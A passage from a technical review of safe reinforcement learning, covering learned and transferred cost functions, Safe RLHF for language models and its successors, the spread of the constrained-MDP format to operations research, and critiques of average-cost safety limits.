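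Learned costs can also be too low. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) examines methods that learn a cost from people's choices between pairs of examples. The standard statistical model for such choices produces a symmetric distribution of costs, but true costs often have a long tail of rare, very bad events. The learned cost then underestimates the true average, so the agent takes too many risks.

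### Carrying safety over to a new robot or task

Chirra and colleagues also used a cost learned with the Point robot to train Doggo. They left readings of the robot's own body out of the cost network so that it would work for both robots. On the Goal task, Doggo finished with a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when it trained on the true cost. The transferred cost worked about as well as the true one, but Doggo learned little with either. In 2023, CPO had reached a return of 12.7 on DoggoGoal1 under a stricter cost limit.

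This transfer was between robots doing the same task, whereas Ray and colleagues had conjectured that costs would carry over between tasks. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing that conjecture by transferring what an agent learned in PointButton1 about the safety of different states to PointGoal1. An agent that kept this knowledge fixed met the cost limit sooner than one trained from scratch, but it performed worse by the end of training because the unsafe situations in the two tasks differ. An agent that kept updating the knowledge also met the limit sooner, and it finished about as well as the one trained from scratch. Tomilin and colleagues likewise found that safety transfer helped on some of their hardest tasks.

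The conjecture holds in part. Knowledge about safety helps an agent when it starts a related task, but the agent still has to adapt that knowledge.

### Safe RLHF

The third direction led to language models. Developers commonly train these with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. People have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. If a user asks how to commit a crime, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

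Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness and treated harm as a cost. Five of the paper's eight authors had also worked on Safety-Gymnasium. The team asked annotators to check each response against 14 categories of harm, then to rank pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69 percent of helpfulness rankings and 67 percent of safety judgements, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

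The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which should give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. The difference between two responses' cost scores predicts which one annotators will rank as more harmful. If one response scores 2 and another −1, the predicted probability that annotators find the first more harmful is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95 percent.

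Dai and colleagues limited the average cost of the language model's responses, with an adjustable safety margin. Ideally, no response would have a positive cost, but they considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They trained the model with PPO-Lagrangian.

Averaging is riskier here than in Safety Gym because the cost can be negative. Nine harmless responses that score −1 and one harmful response that scores 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. In Safety Gym, safe steps have a cost of zero, so they can't cancel out unsafe ones.

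Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful responses and added the successful prompts to the training data. The share of responses that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent on the team's own test prompts. Human judges also rated the model 364 points higher for helpfulness on the Elo scale used in chess, which means they would prefer it to the original about 89 percent of the time.

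The team also tested the 2019 argument against fixed penalties by training with seven fixed cost weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. This supports the argument, although a finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have closed some of the gap.

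### Language models after Safe RLHF

A few months earlier, *BeaverTails* (2023) had applied PPO-Lagrangian to Alpaca-7B. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) cites Ray and colleagues' work on robot navigation for the method that Dai and colleagues used. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as input, and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues had done for robots.

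Later researchers kept the split between reward and cost but changed how they enforce the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights alone and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. It also describes three other successors:

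- HC-RLHF requires the model to be safe with high confidence, where Safe RLHF limits only the average cost.
- RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.
- SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning, which avoids the reinforcement learning stage.

Researchers also reuse the models that Dai and colleagues released. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them as the reward and cost for training Pythia-70m, a language model about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. These experiments show the method can work on small models, but they are little evidence of how well it would work on the far more capable models of 2026.

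### How the format spread

A 2015 survey by García and Fernández listed constraints as one of four groups within safe reinforcement learning, alongside worst-case performance, sensitivity to risk, and other criteria. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the constrained approach as the field's prevalent formalism and Safety Gym as a standard testbed. Gu and colleagues include Safety Gym among the benchmarks they review, and Oh and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium widely used.

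The suites were only partly responsible for making the CMDP the standard formalism. Ray and colleagues already called it the de facto standard within constrained reinforcement learning when they introduced Safety Gym in 2019, two years after CPO appeared. The formalism is also convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an expected total cost has the same mathematical structure as an expected return. Researchers can therefore combine the two into one weighted total and reuse almost any existing algorithm.

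The suites added a common set of tasks and working code. Wachi and colleagues list four shared libraries that contain CPO. OpenAI released one of them with Safety Gym, and the Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium developed two others, SafePO and OmniSafe. A researcher with a new algorithm can download the tasks and the competing methods together.

Recent papers still follow the suites' format. *Safety Modulation* (2025) assigns a cost of 1 to each violation and limits the total. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Lagrangian method as the typical way to solve a CMDP, and *SGPC* (November 2026) poses safe reinforcement learning as a CMDP with a cost limit. In 2026, Belouadah et al. and Chemingui et al. both used Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a cost limit of 25 and CPO as a baseline.

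Many papers don't use the conventional limit of 25. Chirra and colleagues used 35 and 40, and SafeDreamer used 2. But researchers who choose another limit can't compare their scores directly with published results that use 25, so they have a reason to keep it even if it doesn't suit their problem.

### Power grids and chemical plants

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) applied the format outside robotics, with nine environments from operations research, the study of planning and scheduling problems. In one, the agent decides which power generators to run each hour. It earns more reward for spending less on running them, and incurs a cost if it switches a generator on or off too soon or overloads a power line. Other environments involve supply chains, chemical production and maintenance.

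When nothing in one of these problems is random, a conventional optimisation program can calculate the highest reward possible within the constraints. Ramanujam and colleagues could therefore compare each algorithm with the true optimum, an advantage over Safety Gym, where Ray and colleagues had only an unsafe PPO agent for comparison.

They tested eight algorithms from OmniSafe and called a problem solved to a reasonable standard if an algorithm came within 35 percent of the best reward with a cost below 25. At least one algorithm managed this in five of the eight case studies in the main paper, but none did in fuel blending or in two chemical scheduling problems. In these, a small change in one action can make a whole schedule impossible, which makes the multiplier's updates noisy. TRPO-Lagrangian, one of the 2019 baselines, did best overall and met the cost limit in five case studies,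 more than any other algorithm.

In Safety Gym, a cost limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000. The same limit means something different in SafeOR-Gym, where the cost often depends on the size of the violation and some episodes last only 24 steps. Ramanujam and colleagues also picked the best algorithms by a weighted difference between reward and cost, which they calculated for 101 weights. Under the rule Ray and colleagues proposed, any algorithm within the limit would rank above any that exceeded it.

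### A correct cost, a fresh start and one average

The standard tasks give the agent a cost that is always correct. Chirra and colleagues object that a real cost function can be very hard to write. One for a self-driving car would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, and people disagree about what those are. Learning the cost from people helps, but introduces errors. The final cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation was wrong about whether a response was safe in about 14 percent of cases. Their main safety result doesn't depend on this model, because human annotators judged the responses.

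*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic problem that ordinary preferences often mix the task and the safety requirement in unknown proportions. Safe RLHF needs separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and methods that infer constraints from demonstrations need to know the reward the demonstrators were pursuing, so both require someone to separate the task from the safety requirement first. Asking annotators separate questions doesn't help with data already collected without the distinction. For new data, Ray and colleagues could argue that asking them is easy, and the higher agreement among Dai and colleagues' annotators suggests that it also improves the answers.

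Safety Gym also resets after every episode, so any damage the robot does is undone. Many learning algorithms similarly assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues note that this is often false in practice, because an agent may be unable to recover from a catastrophic action. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel dropped the assumption and required their agent to be able to return to a safe starting state.

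This resembles the reversibility that Ray and colleagues rejected, but the two positions are compatible, because some irreversible actions are good and a robot with nobody to reset it still has to avoid getting stuck. A CMDP can also represent permanent damage by sending the agent to a failure state that it can't leave, with a heavy penalty, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe. Someone then has to choose the size of that penalty, a difficulty that constraints were supposed to remove.

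The most disputed assumption is that one average is an adequate measure of safety. Wagner and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and set the limit to zero. Defenders of the CMDP can answer that a small positive limit also controls the chance of any failure. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality behind this:

**P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]**

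If a robot averages 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, at most 1 percent of its episodes include an unsafe step. At the usual limit of 25, the same calculation gives no useful bound, because a probability can't exceed 1. A very low limit can also be too strict. A robot that spends 100 steps in a hazard once in 1,000 episodes averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, ten times a limit of 0.01, although only 0.1 percent of its episodes are unsafe.

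Another answer is to replace the average with a measure of the worst episodes. Ray and colleagues mentioned this in 2019, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes it as an option for handling rare events. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. For example, one robot might take 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while another takes 250 in every tenth episode and none in the rest. Both average 25 per episode, but over the worst tenth of episodes their CVaR is 25 and 250, so a limit on CVaR would distinguish them.

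A single cost can combine different kinds of harm. Ray and colleagues counted a step in a hazard and a collision with a gremlin equally, so a robot could stay within its cost limit even if all of its cost came from collisions. The formalism allows a separate limit for each kind of harm, but tuning for several limits at once is harder, as *LOCU* found with PID control.
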